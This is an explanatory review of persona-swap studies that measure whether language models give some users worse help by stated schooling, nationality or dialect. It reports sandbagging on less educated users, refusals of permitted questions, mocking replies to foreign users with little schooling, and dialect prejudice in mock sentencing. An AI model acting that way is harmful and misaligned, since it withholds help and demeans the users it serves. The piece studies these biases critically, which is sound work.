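# Validity of persona-swap experiments for measuring unequal treatment of AI users

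## What persona-swap experiments measure and what would make them valid

A persona-swap experiment tests whether a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) treats its users unequally. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, changes only the information about the person asking, and compares the answers. If the answers get worse when the user appears to belong to a particular group, the researcher interprets the difference as unequal treatment. That interpretation is open to dispute for everyday chatbot use, because real users seldom introduce themselves the way the users in these tests do.

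Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, ran a swap of this kind on Claude Opus, a 2024 model. In one test, they asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs. One version of the prompt contained only the question. Other versions began with a bio, a short self-description of the user. One bio introduced Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Another introduced Alexei, who came from a small village in Russia, had little schooling, and wrote in halting English about fishing, old cars and folk music. Claude answered correctly when there was no bio and when the other users asked, but it declined to answer Alexei and suggested a subject closer to his interests.

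One refusal proves little, since a language model chooses its words partly at random and may answer differently the next time. Researchers therefore repeat the swap over hundreds of questions and compare averages. The quantity they measure is the effect of a cue, where a cue is anything in the input that could tell a model which group a user belongs to:

effect of a cue = mean outcome with the cue − mean outcome in the comparison

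The outcome can be the share of correct answers, the share of refusals, or a number such as a recommended salary. For example, if a model answered 90% of questions correctly without a bio and 82% with one, the bio's effect would be −8 percentage points.

The size of the measured effect can depend on which answers are compared. Some studies compare answers given with a cue about the user to a baseline, the model's answers to the same questions with no information about the user. Others compare a cue for one group with a cue for another. If a model scores 8 points lower whenever a bio precedes the question, regardless of whom it describes, the baseline comparison would show a large effect and the comparison between groups would show none.

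Some differences between groups are useful tailoring rather than faults. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions being a strategy executive at a consulting firm, which signals high status but also gives the model a fair reason to answer differently. Researchers therefore look for disparities, meaning differences between groups in outcomes where group membership should not matter. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, chose their questions to fit this definition. Their salary prompts, for instance, state the job, the city, and the applicant's education and experience, so race and gender should not affect the answer.

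### Origins in hiring audits

Persona-swap experiments derive from the correspondence audit, in which researchers answer real advertisements with applications from invented people and vary one detail at random. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of six model families, traces the use of names in such tests to this work in labour economics.

In the most influential example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Half of the résumés had distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and half had distinctively African-American names, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. A White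 name raised the callback rate by 3.20 percentage points, about as much as eight extra years of experience did.

Earlier audits had sent pairs of actors to interviews. Critics objected that two actors always differ in more than race, and that the actors knew the study's purpose and might behave in ways that produced the expected result. Sending résumés instead of actors removed both problems. The names were assigned to the résumés at random, so only the names could explain the gap.

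That claim is about names, though, which are not the same thing as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that their results do not represent the average African-American, who may not have such a distinctive name. They also considered the objection that an employer who reads "Latoya" might be reacting to a presumed poor background. If so, names that less educated mothers tend to choose should draw fewer callbacks. Massachusetts birth records did not support this. Within each of the four groups by race and sex, names from better educated families drew slightly fewer callbacks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

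Birth records show who bears a name, but employers act on the impression it gives. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people which race they associated with a series of names. Respondents recognised names commonly given by Black mothers as Black 91.8% of the time when the names came from the least educated quarter of mothers, but only 59.5% when they came from the most educated quarter. This is a problem for researchers because the names that signal race most clearly are also the ones most tied to low schooling. In New York records for 1994 to 2012, only 18.9% of Black children had a name more common among Black than White families.

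In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) then asked about class directly in five surveys with a total of 11,530 respondents. In three of the surveys, respondents credited people with typically Black or Hispanic names with less education and lower incomes than people with White names, and respondents to a fourth placed them in a lower social class. Some of the gap in perceived class remained even when respondents learned that the person held an Ivy League degree. Crabtree and colleagues leave open what to do about this. If people discriminate by race partly because they associate race with class, removing the class signal would remove part of the discrimination under study. But if the aim is to isolate race, the class signal confounds the test. Researchers therefore need to state their aim.

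Tests on language models use the same method and have the same problem. They improve on the original in one respect, since a model can receive the identical question under every name, while an employer would notice getting the same résumé four times. But the tests are less realistic. Bertrand and Mullainathan observed the decisions of real employers and varied something that every applicant puts on a résumé, whereas users don't ordinarily put a bio in front of a science question.

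### Cues, construct validity and external validity

Cues differ in how openly they reveal the user's identity. An explicit cue states it, as in "I am a non-native speaker with little schooling". An implicit cue hints at it through a name, a dialect, a spelling habit, a choice of topic, or an earlier conversation. Abeliuk and colleagues point out that every message is written in some style, but a stated identity appears only when a user volunteers it.

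Persona-swap results depend on two kinds of validity. One is construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. The usual threat to it is a confound, something that changes along with the cue and could explain the difference in answers. Alexei and Dr. Williams differ in schooling, but also in sex, country, hobbies and grammar. When Claude declined to answer the question about ovulation, it told Alexei that the subject had nothing to do with the fishing, cars and folk music he had mentioned. That refusal doesn't show that Claude was responding to his schooling. To address this problem, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wrote pairs of bios with the same hobbies and closely matched language, so that schooling was the main difference.

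External validity is whether a test result holds outside the test, here for real users of a deployed system with its standing instructions, memory and filters. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, link it to how often a cue is available to a model in real conversations. Names and earlier messages are often available, but explicit statements of identity are less likely to be. Abeliuk and colleagues add that extreme or implausible cues can distort or understate the bias that operates in deployment. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their own set-up does not often occur in practice, and that the bios a language model wrote for them may caricature the people described and so exaggerate the results.

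Improving one kind of validity often weakens the other. A bare label such as "the user is a Black male" changes very little else in the prompt, but few users write that way. A passage of real dialect is more realistic, but it also introduces differences in grammar, formality and region. Tonneau and colleagues describe this as a general drawback of realism. Both they and Weeber and colleagues found that different cues for the same group can lead to different conclusions, which makes the problem more serious.

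### From the effect of a cue to a gap between groups

Reports of persona-swap experiments often confuse whether a model reacts to a particular cue with whether members of the group it signals get worse answers in everyday use. An experiment can answer the first question fairly directly, but the second also depends on how people write to chatbots, which no experiment on prompts can reveal.

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) draws the same distinction in economics. It separates direct discrimination, the effect of perceived group membership with everything else held fixed, from total discrimination, the whole disparity among equally qualified people. Audits measure direct discrimination. The paper's example is the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, about a company that required a high school diploma for internal transfers, regardless of race. An audit that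 swapped the race of applicants and kept the diploma fixed would have found no difference in treatment, yet the rule shut out Black employees who could do the work but had been denied the schooling.

Bohren and colleagues also show how large the difference can be, using hiring managers' ratings of résumés. Changing a White name to a Black one while keeping work experience the same made a small, statistically insignificant difference to the ratings. When the researchers also gave the Black applicants the more limited work experience that earlier discrimination would have left them with, their rated likelihood of being hired was about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread) below that of the White applicants.

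Suppose a chatbot answers badly spelled questions less accurately, whoever sends them. An experiment that changes the stated identity and keeps the spelling fixed will find no effect, but a group whose members misspell more often will still get less accurate answers.

A simple formula connects the two questions. Take a group's average accuracy to be the model's accuracy on questions with no cue, plus the effect of each cue multiplied by how often the group shows it. Subtract the average for group B from the average for group A. The baseline accuracy cancels out and leaves:

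gap between A and B ≈ sum over all cues of (share of A's questions that show the cue − share of B's) × effect of the cue

The calculation is a simple relative of the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a standard method in economics for splitting a gap between groups into its sources. Bohren and colleagues adapt that decomposition for their own measure. The figures below are invented for illustration.

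| Cue | Effect on accuracy | Share of A's questions | Share of B's questions | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated lack of schooling | −8 points | 2% | 0% | −0.16 points |
| Misspelling | −3 points | 50% | 10% | −1.20 points |
| Both | | | | −1.36 points |

The stated lack of schooling has a much larger effect per question and would make the more striking experimental result, but it accounts for only about an eighth of the gap. The misspelling does less than half as much harm per question but contributes seven and a half times as much to the gap, because it is common in one group and uncommon in the other. A cue that both groups show equally often adds nothing to the gap, however strongly the model reacts to it.

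Each part of this sum depends on a different kind of validity. Construct validity fails if the 8 points come partly from a bio's broken grammar and hobbies, because multiplying them by the share of users who state their schooling then gives a wrong answer. External validity fails if nobody knows the shares, or if the deployed product responds differently from the bare model in the test.

The formula also assumes that the effects of separate cues add up, but Abeliuk and colleagues warn that cues in combination may do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that everyone in group A who states a lack of schooling also misspells, and that the two cues together produce a drop of 8 points instead of 11 because misspelling has no further effect once the user has stated a lack of schooling. The gap shrinks only from 1.36 to 1.30 points, because so few people show both cues. An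 interaction between two common cues, such as dialect and topic, could change the gap far more.

A further assumption is that both groups make the same requests. If hard questions make up 40% of one group's use and 30% of the other's, and the model is 10 points less accurate on hard questions, the groups' average accuracy will differ by 1 point even if the model doesn't react to identity. Whether that counts as unequal treatment depends on which users are compared. Bohren and colleagues insist that any study of discrimination must define what makes two people equally qualified. A chatbot study would similarly have to define what makes two requests the same.

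Records of real use give a first idea of how often users disclose personal information. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected 1.24 million messages from the ChatGPT histories of users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of the messages. The median user had disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history. But the 34.5% figure combines twenty categories of personal information, so it doesn't measure the share of questions in which users state their schooling.

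Counting messages can still understate how often a model receives an explicit cue. Many assistants now keep facts about a user between conversations, so a single remark about leaving school early could influence every later answer. In the invented example, if memory supplied the remark with 15% of group A's questions, the remark would contribute as much to the gap as the misspelling.

Messages can carry demographic cues even when users don't state their demographics. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages with explicit demographic statements and asked another language model, Llama 3.3, to infer users' demographics from the rest. It identified country and gender much more accurately than simple baselines, but it misclassified half of the women as men, often because it associated technical subjects with men. A woman who asks about programming may therefore show a cue associated with men,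 so researchers who count how often each group shows a cue have to start with what its members write.

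## Experiments in which the user states who they are

In the simplest persona-swap experiments, the prompt states who the user is, so the model doesn't have to infer it. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) includes an early example. Each question followed a bio that described the user as either "very educated" or "very uneducated". The questions came from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories that tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. When *TruthfulQA* appeared, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

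Perez and colleagues reported that models gave more wrong answers to the user with little education. They called this sandbagging, meaning that a model performs below its ability when the user seems unable to check the answer. One possible cause is that developers train chatbots using people's ratings of sample answers, and a rater who believes a misconception may prefer the answer that repeats it. A model could learn from such ratings to tell less educated people what they probably already believe.

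Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that this experiment covered one trait and one set of questions, used no publicly available model, and reported no baseline. Without a baseline, the gap could mean that the uneducated bio lowered accuracy or that the educated bio raised it.

An attempt to reproduce the effect on other questions failed. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) put the two kinds of bio before 750 reasoning tasks and tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy fell by about 1% with either bio, and the models did 0.1% better for the uneducated user than for the educated one. None of these differences was statistically significant. Some of the tasks were cognitive reflection puzzles, which have a tempting wrong answer, so sandbagging could have shown up.

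For any single model, though, this null result is fairly weak evidence. If a model gets about 80% of 750 tasks right, chance alone can shift the difference between two conditions by around 4 points, which is enough to hide a real loss of 2 or 3 points.

### Accuracy by schooling, English and country

Poole-Dayan and colleagues first posted their paper in June 2024 and presented it at the AAAI conference in January 2026. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B on all 817 TruthfulQA questions and on 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset. These models date from early 2024 or before, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

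Every question was multiple choice. The researchers told the model to give one of the answer choices and nothing else, and placed the bio directly before the question. They marked each reply as correct, incorrect or refused, where "refused" meant the model chose none of the options. Because they reported correct replies as a share of all replies, a refusal lowers accuracy as much as a mistake.

The first experiment used four bios, one for each combination of higher or lower education and native or non-native English. Two were for Dr. Williams and Alexei. The others were for Dr. Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai who described her English as "not so perfect", and Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'". The researchers adapted Dr. Williams's bio from Perez and colleagues and had a language model write the other three.

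On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the users with little schooling and for the non-native speakers than with no bio. On SciQ, Claude was less accurate for both users with little schooling, Llama 3 showed a weakly significant loss for the non-native speakers, and GPT-4's small losses for the less educated users were not significant. Overall, accuracy fell furthest for Alexei, who had both little schooling and limited English.

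The TruthfulQA results offer some support for the sandbagging explanation. The set includes 437 questions classed as adversarial because they target a weakness in models' truthfulness. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did significantly worse for the less educated users on these questions but not on the other 380.

A second experiment, on country of origin, used human-written bios adapted from the web pages of real PhD students. The researchers changed the names, countries and universities but kept the original grammar and typing errors. Each bio had a male and a female version for the United States, Iran and China. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no significant differences between countries.

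Claude's accuracy did change with the user's bio, falling with some bios and rising with others. On TruthfulQA, it scored 78.2% without a bio, 75.8% with the Iranian man's bio and 72.3% with the Iranian woman's, but 82.2% with the Chinese man's and 81.0% with the Chinese woman's. On SciQ, the Iranian bios lowered its score by 2.7 and 4.3 points.

The experiment made 36 comparisons with the baseline, covering three models, two question sets and six bios. At the most lenient significance threshold, a comparison with no real difference would still appear significant one time in ten, so about four significant results would be expected by chance. There were eight, seven of them for Claude. Claude's overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be luck, but any one borderline result could be.

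Poole-Dayan and colleagues then used bios of people from the same three countries with little schooling. They found no suitable ones online, so they generated them with a model and edited them. Claude's SciQ score fell from 95.6% to about 92% for the American users, 83–85% for the Chinese users and 80% for the Iranian users. Llama 3's SciQ score fell 12 to 15 points for each country, and GPT-4's fell 2 to 3 points.

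Those comparisons still mix schooling with writing style and personal detail. The pairs of bios with identical hobbies and closely matched language give a cleaner test, and the results look rather different:

| Model | Question set | No bio | US, more schooling | US, less schooling | Iran, more schooling | Iran, less schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
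| GPT-4 | SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |

GPT-4 shows no significant difference for any of these bios. Its losses with the other bios may therefore have come from something other than schooling, such as style.

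The effect of a user's having less schooling on Claude's SciQ score depends heavily on the user's country. The score drops by about 2.4 points for the American user and 25.5 points for the Iranian user, so an average of the two drops would not describe either user.

Llama 3's results are harder to interpret. All of these bios lowered its SciQ score, but the bio of the well-educated American lowered it by 21 points and that of the less educated American by only 14. The less educated American is therefore worse off than a user with no bio but almost 7 points better off than the well-educated American. The bios based on real students had not lowered Llama 3's SciQ score at all, so having a bio doesn't by itself explain the loss either. Most of these bios also raised its TruthfulQA score, by up to 6 points.

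Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that all three models underperform for less educated and non-native users. Their data support this most strongly for Claude, especially for its answers to users from abroad with little schooling.

### Refusals and condescending language

Claude's refusals were also concentrated among foreign users with little schooling. Averaged over both question sets, it refused 10.9% of their questions, compared with 3.61% of questions without a bio, 3.01% from Americans with little schooling, and 3.77% from well-educated foreign users. Neither trait made much difference by itself. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused slightly less often with a bio than without one.

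The paper's most quoted figure, 43.74%, is the share of Claude's refusals to less educated users that contained condescending, patronising or mocking language. The researchers read and annotated the refusals by hand. The university's announcement, MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, also links the figure to refusals. Since Claude refused no more than 10.9% of questions from any of these groups, condescending refusals made up at most about 5% of its replies to less educated users. The share of refusals with such language was below 1% for well-educated users and for the other two models.

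"Refusal" describes some of these replies only loosely. Among the condescending examples in the paper, one gives Alexei the correct answer, a bar graph, and another correctly states that Greek and Roman statues were painted. If the annotated refusals included such replies, some users were mocked but still received the information.

In other replies, Claude declined to answer questions from less educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects including nuclear power, anatomy, women's health, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users.

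### Why the answers might change

Contempt for the user would explain the patronising tone of the mocking replies, but it does not fit two other results. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compare the replies with the tendency of native English speakers to judge non-native speakers as less intelligent and less competent, an attitude a model could pick up from its training text. But Claude scored above its baseline for Chinese doctoral students, which a general contempt for foreigners would not produce. Nor did its refusals rise for Americans like Jimmy, as they should have if it had a general contempt for people with little schooling.

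Many of the replies don't address the user. Asked what a monkey would learn in a human household, Claude began, "I tink da monkey gonna learn". Another reply opened with a stage direction about speaking broken English. A third, to a question about the amniotic egg, claimed expertise in car repair and whittling, which are Jimmy's hobbies. In these cases Claude seems to have continued the character in the bio. Language models first learn by predicting how a text continues, so a prompt that opens with a first-person speech can lead them to continue in that voice. A character with little schooling would not know about amniotic eggs, so playing that character would mean giving a wrong answer or none.

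Research on role-play makes this explanation more plausible. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) assigned personas to the models themselves and found that their accuracy on multiple-choice questions varied with the persona. Accuracy varied more in a small Llama model than in a larger one.

In *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, Tan and Lee (2025) asked five models to play a person called Blake replying to a person called Alex in 100 social scenarios, half of which gave Blake power over Alex. They varied the stated identities of both people, which produced 11,200 replies per model. Another model judged whether each reply was better or worse than one written with no identities stated. For Gemma 2, Blake's identity affected the quality of the replies more than Alex's did. When Gemma 2 played an old person speaking to a young one, it used words such as "honey" and "kid", so the role a model is given can make its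 replies condescending.

Tan and Lee's experiment is poor evidence about how chatbots treat users, because a character speaks every line. Quality also wasn't simply higher for privileged listeners, since in all five models it was lowest when a man addressed a man. But the experiment points to a danger for persona swaps. If a model mistakes the user's bio for its own role, the researcher will measure the effect of role-play and report it as treatment of the user.

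Caution could also produce refusals. Claude told one user that a question's terminology seemed to lie beyond the experience of life in "your small village", and that it did not want to guess and risk misleading them. Jad Kabbara, one of the researchers, suggested to MIT News that training may encourage models to withhold information from some users to avoid misinforming them. This is a poor justification, because Claude gave other users the correct answer without guessing. Caution also cannot explain why a model would choose a wrong option instead of declining. Some refusals seem intended to prevent misuse instead. For example, Claude told an Iranian user that explaining a process used in nuclear power plants would be "illegal and unethical".

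Finally, a model may take the bio as a request to tailor the answer. People don't usually mention fishing and folk music before a science question unless they think it relevant, and Claude gave Alexei's listed interests as its reason for not discussing ovulation. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found more direct signs of this in *The Personalization Trap*. They gave models a user profile before asking about other people's emotions, then examined the written reasoning behind wrong answers. Most of the reasoning models had used the profile in their analysis and often gave it too much weight.

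These explanations can all be true of different replies, or even of the same one. When Claude told Alexei that the answer was a bar graph, it addressed him by name, got the answer right and imitated his accent. A follow-up could separate the causes by changing one feature of the prompt at a time:

- To test for role-play, researchers could describe the user in the third person, or tell the model to answer in its own voice. If the losses disappear, role-play caused them.
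- To test for caution, they could follow each refusal with a request for the letter of the best answer. A model that then picks correctly had the knowledge and withheld it. They could also have the user mention that a teacher will check the answer.
- To test for mistaken tailoring, they could add that the bio has no bearing on the question. They could also use a placebo swap, a change that carries no information about the group, by giving a well-educated user Alexei's hobbies.

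Contempt is the hardest explanation to test directly. It becomes more likely if mockery and lower accuracy persist after all these changes, and if annotators who don't know who a reply was written for still find it condescending.

The causes matter for external validity because some would be more likely than others to carry over to ordinary use. Role-play may depend on a long first-person speech at the start of the prompt, which few users write. Caution and mistaken tailoring require only that the model has a fact about the user, whatever the source.

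### Tailored answers and unequal answers

If Alexei asks how the water cycle works, short sentences and an example from a river may serve him better than textbook vocabulary. Such tailoring is legitimate as long as the information is still correct and complete, but a wrong or withheld answer is a disparity. Multiple-choice tests make the two easy to distinguish, because the correct option is the same for everyone and simpler wording cannot lower the score.

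Open-ended advice is harder to judge because the best answer can depend on the user. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) paired 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum with user bios modelled on the method of Poole-Dayan and colleagues. The bios varied race, gender and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height), and 70% also signalled an eating disorder. Another model rated the safety of three recent models' answers. Safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points when a bio disclosed an eating disorder. Tailoring should have this effect, since ordinary weight-loss advice can harm someone with anorexia.

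The same experiment also found differences that are harder to defend. Answers were safer for women than for men and for White users than for Black or Asian users, mostly by less than 5 points. They were about 15 points safer for low-BMI users in two models and 25 points safer in the third. Wang and colleagues link the pattern to a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin White women. That interpretation is reasonable for race and gender but less clear for BMI, because a very thin person who wants to lose more weight may be in more immediate physical danger, so some extra caution is justified.

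Some of the gap could also come from the scoring. The judging model received the bio along with the answer, so it may have rated similar answers differently for different users. The clinician who checked its ratings examined only answers to questions without bios, so that check could not detect such a bias.

In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) placed a single sentence, such as "I'm Black" or "I'm an immigrant", before 1,307 social media posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or distress, and collected replies from six models. They compared nine marginalised identities with four majority ones, and added "student" and "teacher" to see whether any personal detail would change the replies. Refusal rates for marginalised and majority identities differed by at most 2 points in all but one comparison, and no model refused marginalised writers more often.

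The explanations for the writers' distress did change. On one set of posts, 8.7% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's replies to marginalised writers suggested that the writer's identity was a cause of the distress, compared with 0.3% of its replies to majority writers, although the posts gave no such reason. For immigrants the figure was 34%. The student and teacher labels almost never had this effect. In response to the same post, which was about rent and did not mention immigration, a model's reply to a White writer mentioned "financial worries", while its reply to an immigrant mentioned "your immigration status".

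Pointing a transgender writer to a transgender helpline is tailoring, but replacing the writer's own account of a problem with a guess based on identity is closer to a disparity, even when the tone is kind. Goel and colleagues add that such a guess may sometimes be right, and that they did not measure how the people concerned would react to it.

*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in a smaller experiment. The researchers asked 50 mental health questions three times each in every condition. The answers mentioned the user's identity 39 times when the user was LGBTQIA+ and twice when the user was straight. Only one answer in the whole experiment was incomplete. A test that counted only refusals and accuracy would miss such differences.

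### Caricatured bios and the argument from memory

The bios support the worry about caricature that Poole-Dayan and colleagues raise. Dr. Williams is "world-renowned", plays the violin and volunteers in schools. Jimmy says, "My life's simple, but it suits me just fine". A model that does worse for Jimmy than for Dr. Williams might be reacting to opposite stereotypes, and most people fall somewhere between them.

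Caricature does not explain all of the losses. For well-educated Iranians, Claude scored lower with the bios based on real students (91.3% and 92.9% on SciQ) than with the model-written one (94.8%). But a model wrote every bio of a person with little schooling, so the largest losses have not been tested with human-written bios. A useful follow-up would ask people who left school early to write their own introductions.

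Poole-Dayan and colleagues respond to the criticism that their prompts are unrealistic by noting that memory features such as ChatGPT's can give a model something like a bio that the user never wrote. This is a good answer to the objection that explicit cues are rare, but a weaker one to the objection that the bios are caricatures, because a stored note might record only that the user left school at fourteen and leave out the fishing, the folk music and the broken English. In the matched pairs, Claude's loss was small for the American user and very large for the Iranian user, so the effect through memory could be anywhere from small to very large.

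Fang and colleagues tested the argument more directly by placing profiles in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) as if a memory feature had supplied them. They wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of 30 profiles and tested 15 models on questions about what a person in a short story would feel. Before the test, they removed nine of the 42 questions because human reviewers thought the answer might reasonably depend on a person's background, so the answers to the remaining questions should have been the same for every user.

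Adding a profile changed accuracy significantly in 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% with no profile, 80.1% with advantaged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. Most of its loss came from having any profile, since the two kinds differed by less than 3 points. Six models did significantly better for advantaged users, by 1 to 5 points, while one did almost 7 points better for disadvantaged users. The no-profile scores are based on 33 questions, so a single answer can move them by 3 points.

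Fang and colleagues also used 500 examples to train two small models to treat such profiles as irrelevant. In one model, advantaged users went from leading by 5.5 points to trailing by 2.3, and in the other their lead shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. These results fit the idea that models wrongly treat background facts as a request to tailor their answers, but they don't prove it, because the training also rewarded correct answers and both models improved on a general knowledge test.

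These experiments make the argument from memory credible, but they don't show what deployed memory does, because researchers invented the profiles and chose which ones to insert. They also don't establish how much of the original penalty came from stated identity. Jimmy says that he had little schooling, but he also drops his g's and writes "ain't", and either the statement or the dialect could have changed the answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) examines whether the penalty depends on an explicit statement of identity or persists when dialect alone signals who the user is.

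## Experiments that change how the user writes

Researchers can test the effect of a user's writing as an implicit cue, separately from a stated identity, by leaving out the bio and changing only the form of the request. They rewrite a question in a dialect, with mistakes, or in less fluent English, then compare the model's answers to the original and the rewritten version.

Changing how the user writes is closer to ordinary use than adding a bio, but unlike a bio, it also changes the question itself. If the answer gets worse, the model may have inferred something about the writer, or it may have understood the request less well.

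### What models infer about a writer from dialect

Sociolinguists study attitudes to speech with the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique to language models. They compared African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, with Standard American English (SAE). Their method, matched-guise probing, has four steps:

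1. Collect pairs of texts with the same meaning. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in AAVE, each with an SAE translation. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation began "I am so happy when I wake up".
2. Put each text into an unfinished sentence about its author, such as: A person who says "…" tends to be.
3. Record how probable the model considers each of a list of adjectives, such as "intelligent" or "lazy", as the next word.
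4. Compare the probabilities within each pair, and average the result over all pairs.

The score for an adjective is:

association with AAVE = average of log (probability after the AAVE text ÷ probability after the SAE text)

For example, if a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the AAVE version and 1% after the SAE version, the ratio is 2 and the score, which is the ratio's logarithm, is positive. This means the model associates "lazy" more with AAVE. A score of zero means the dialect made no difference.

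Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They also asked the models about Black people directly, with no dialect in the prompt. The two methods gave opposite results. When the prompt named race, GPT-4 associated Black people most strongly with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When only dialect signalled race, its strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

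The contrast also appeared in the models' decisions. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, unrelated to the crime. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in AAVE and 62.1% of those who wrote in SAE. Among defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they sentenced 27.7% of AAVE writers and 22.8% of SAE writers to death. They also matched AAVE writers with less prestigious jobs.

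The contrast may arise because developers train models not to make openly racist statements but seldom test what they infer from dialect. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on people's ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of adjectives linked to people explicitly identified as Black rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while that of adjectives linked to AAVE rose only from −1.15 to −1.03.

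These experiments test how a model judges a writer. They don't measure whether it gives some users worse help, because the person who wrote the tweet never asks the model for anything and the model never replies to them. The results are a reason to suspect unequal help, but a model could associate AAVE with ignorance and still answer its speakers' science questions correctly.

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) extended the method to seven German dialects and ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. They showed each model two passages, one in dialect and one in standard German, and asked it to match the writers with adjectives or with options such as jobs and homes. In the job task, GPT-5 Mini gave the dialect writer the job needing less education, such as farm work, about 95% of the time (a score of 0.91, where 1 means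 that every choice followed the stereotype).

That figure measures how consistent the preference was, not how strong it was. The model sees both writers at once and has to match each to a job, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every choice. A chatbot normally has only one user at a time and doesn't have to choose between users.

Bui and colleagues also replaced the passages with labels such as "writes in Bavarian German dialect". In the decision task, the label and the passage produced significantly different bias in 52 of 60 comparisons, and the label produced more in 88% of them. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who named a race instead of a dialect. Safety training may have taught models to avoid insulting racial groups but not dialect speakers, which could explain the difference.

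### How models reply to speakers of different varieties

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 informal messages in ten varieties of English: standard American and British, AAVE, and the English of India, Ireland, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria, Scotland and Singapore. Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies on five-point scales.

When GPT-3.5 simply replied to a message, speakers of the eight less prestigious varieties rated its replies worse on most qualities than speakers of the two standard varieties did. On average, they rated the replies 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping, 15% more condescending and 9% worse at understanding the message, but also about 10% more respectful. AAVE speakers were the only group of the eight who did not find the replies more stereotyping.

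These percentages don't isolate the effect of dialect, because the messages also differed in type. The Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan and Nigerian texts were personal letters, the Singaporean ones were text messages, and the standard American and British ones were Reddit posts about cities. Even a perfectly fair model would reply differently to a personal letter and a Reddit post. The raters differed too, since each judged replies to their own variety, and some groups may rate more severely than others. The study's strength is that it records how speakers received the replies, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

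Later work has matched the requests more closely. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used pairs of reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE), covering mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning. The AAVE versions came from ReDial, a dataset of problems rewritten by AAVE speakers. Every model family Yang tested reasoned less well in AAVE, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is direct evidence about the quality of help, since both versions of a problem have the same correct answer.

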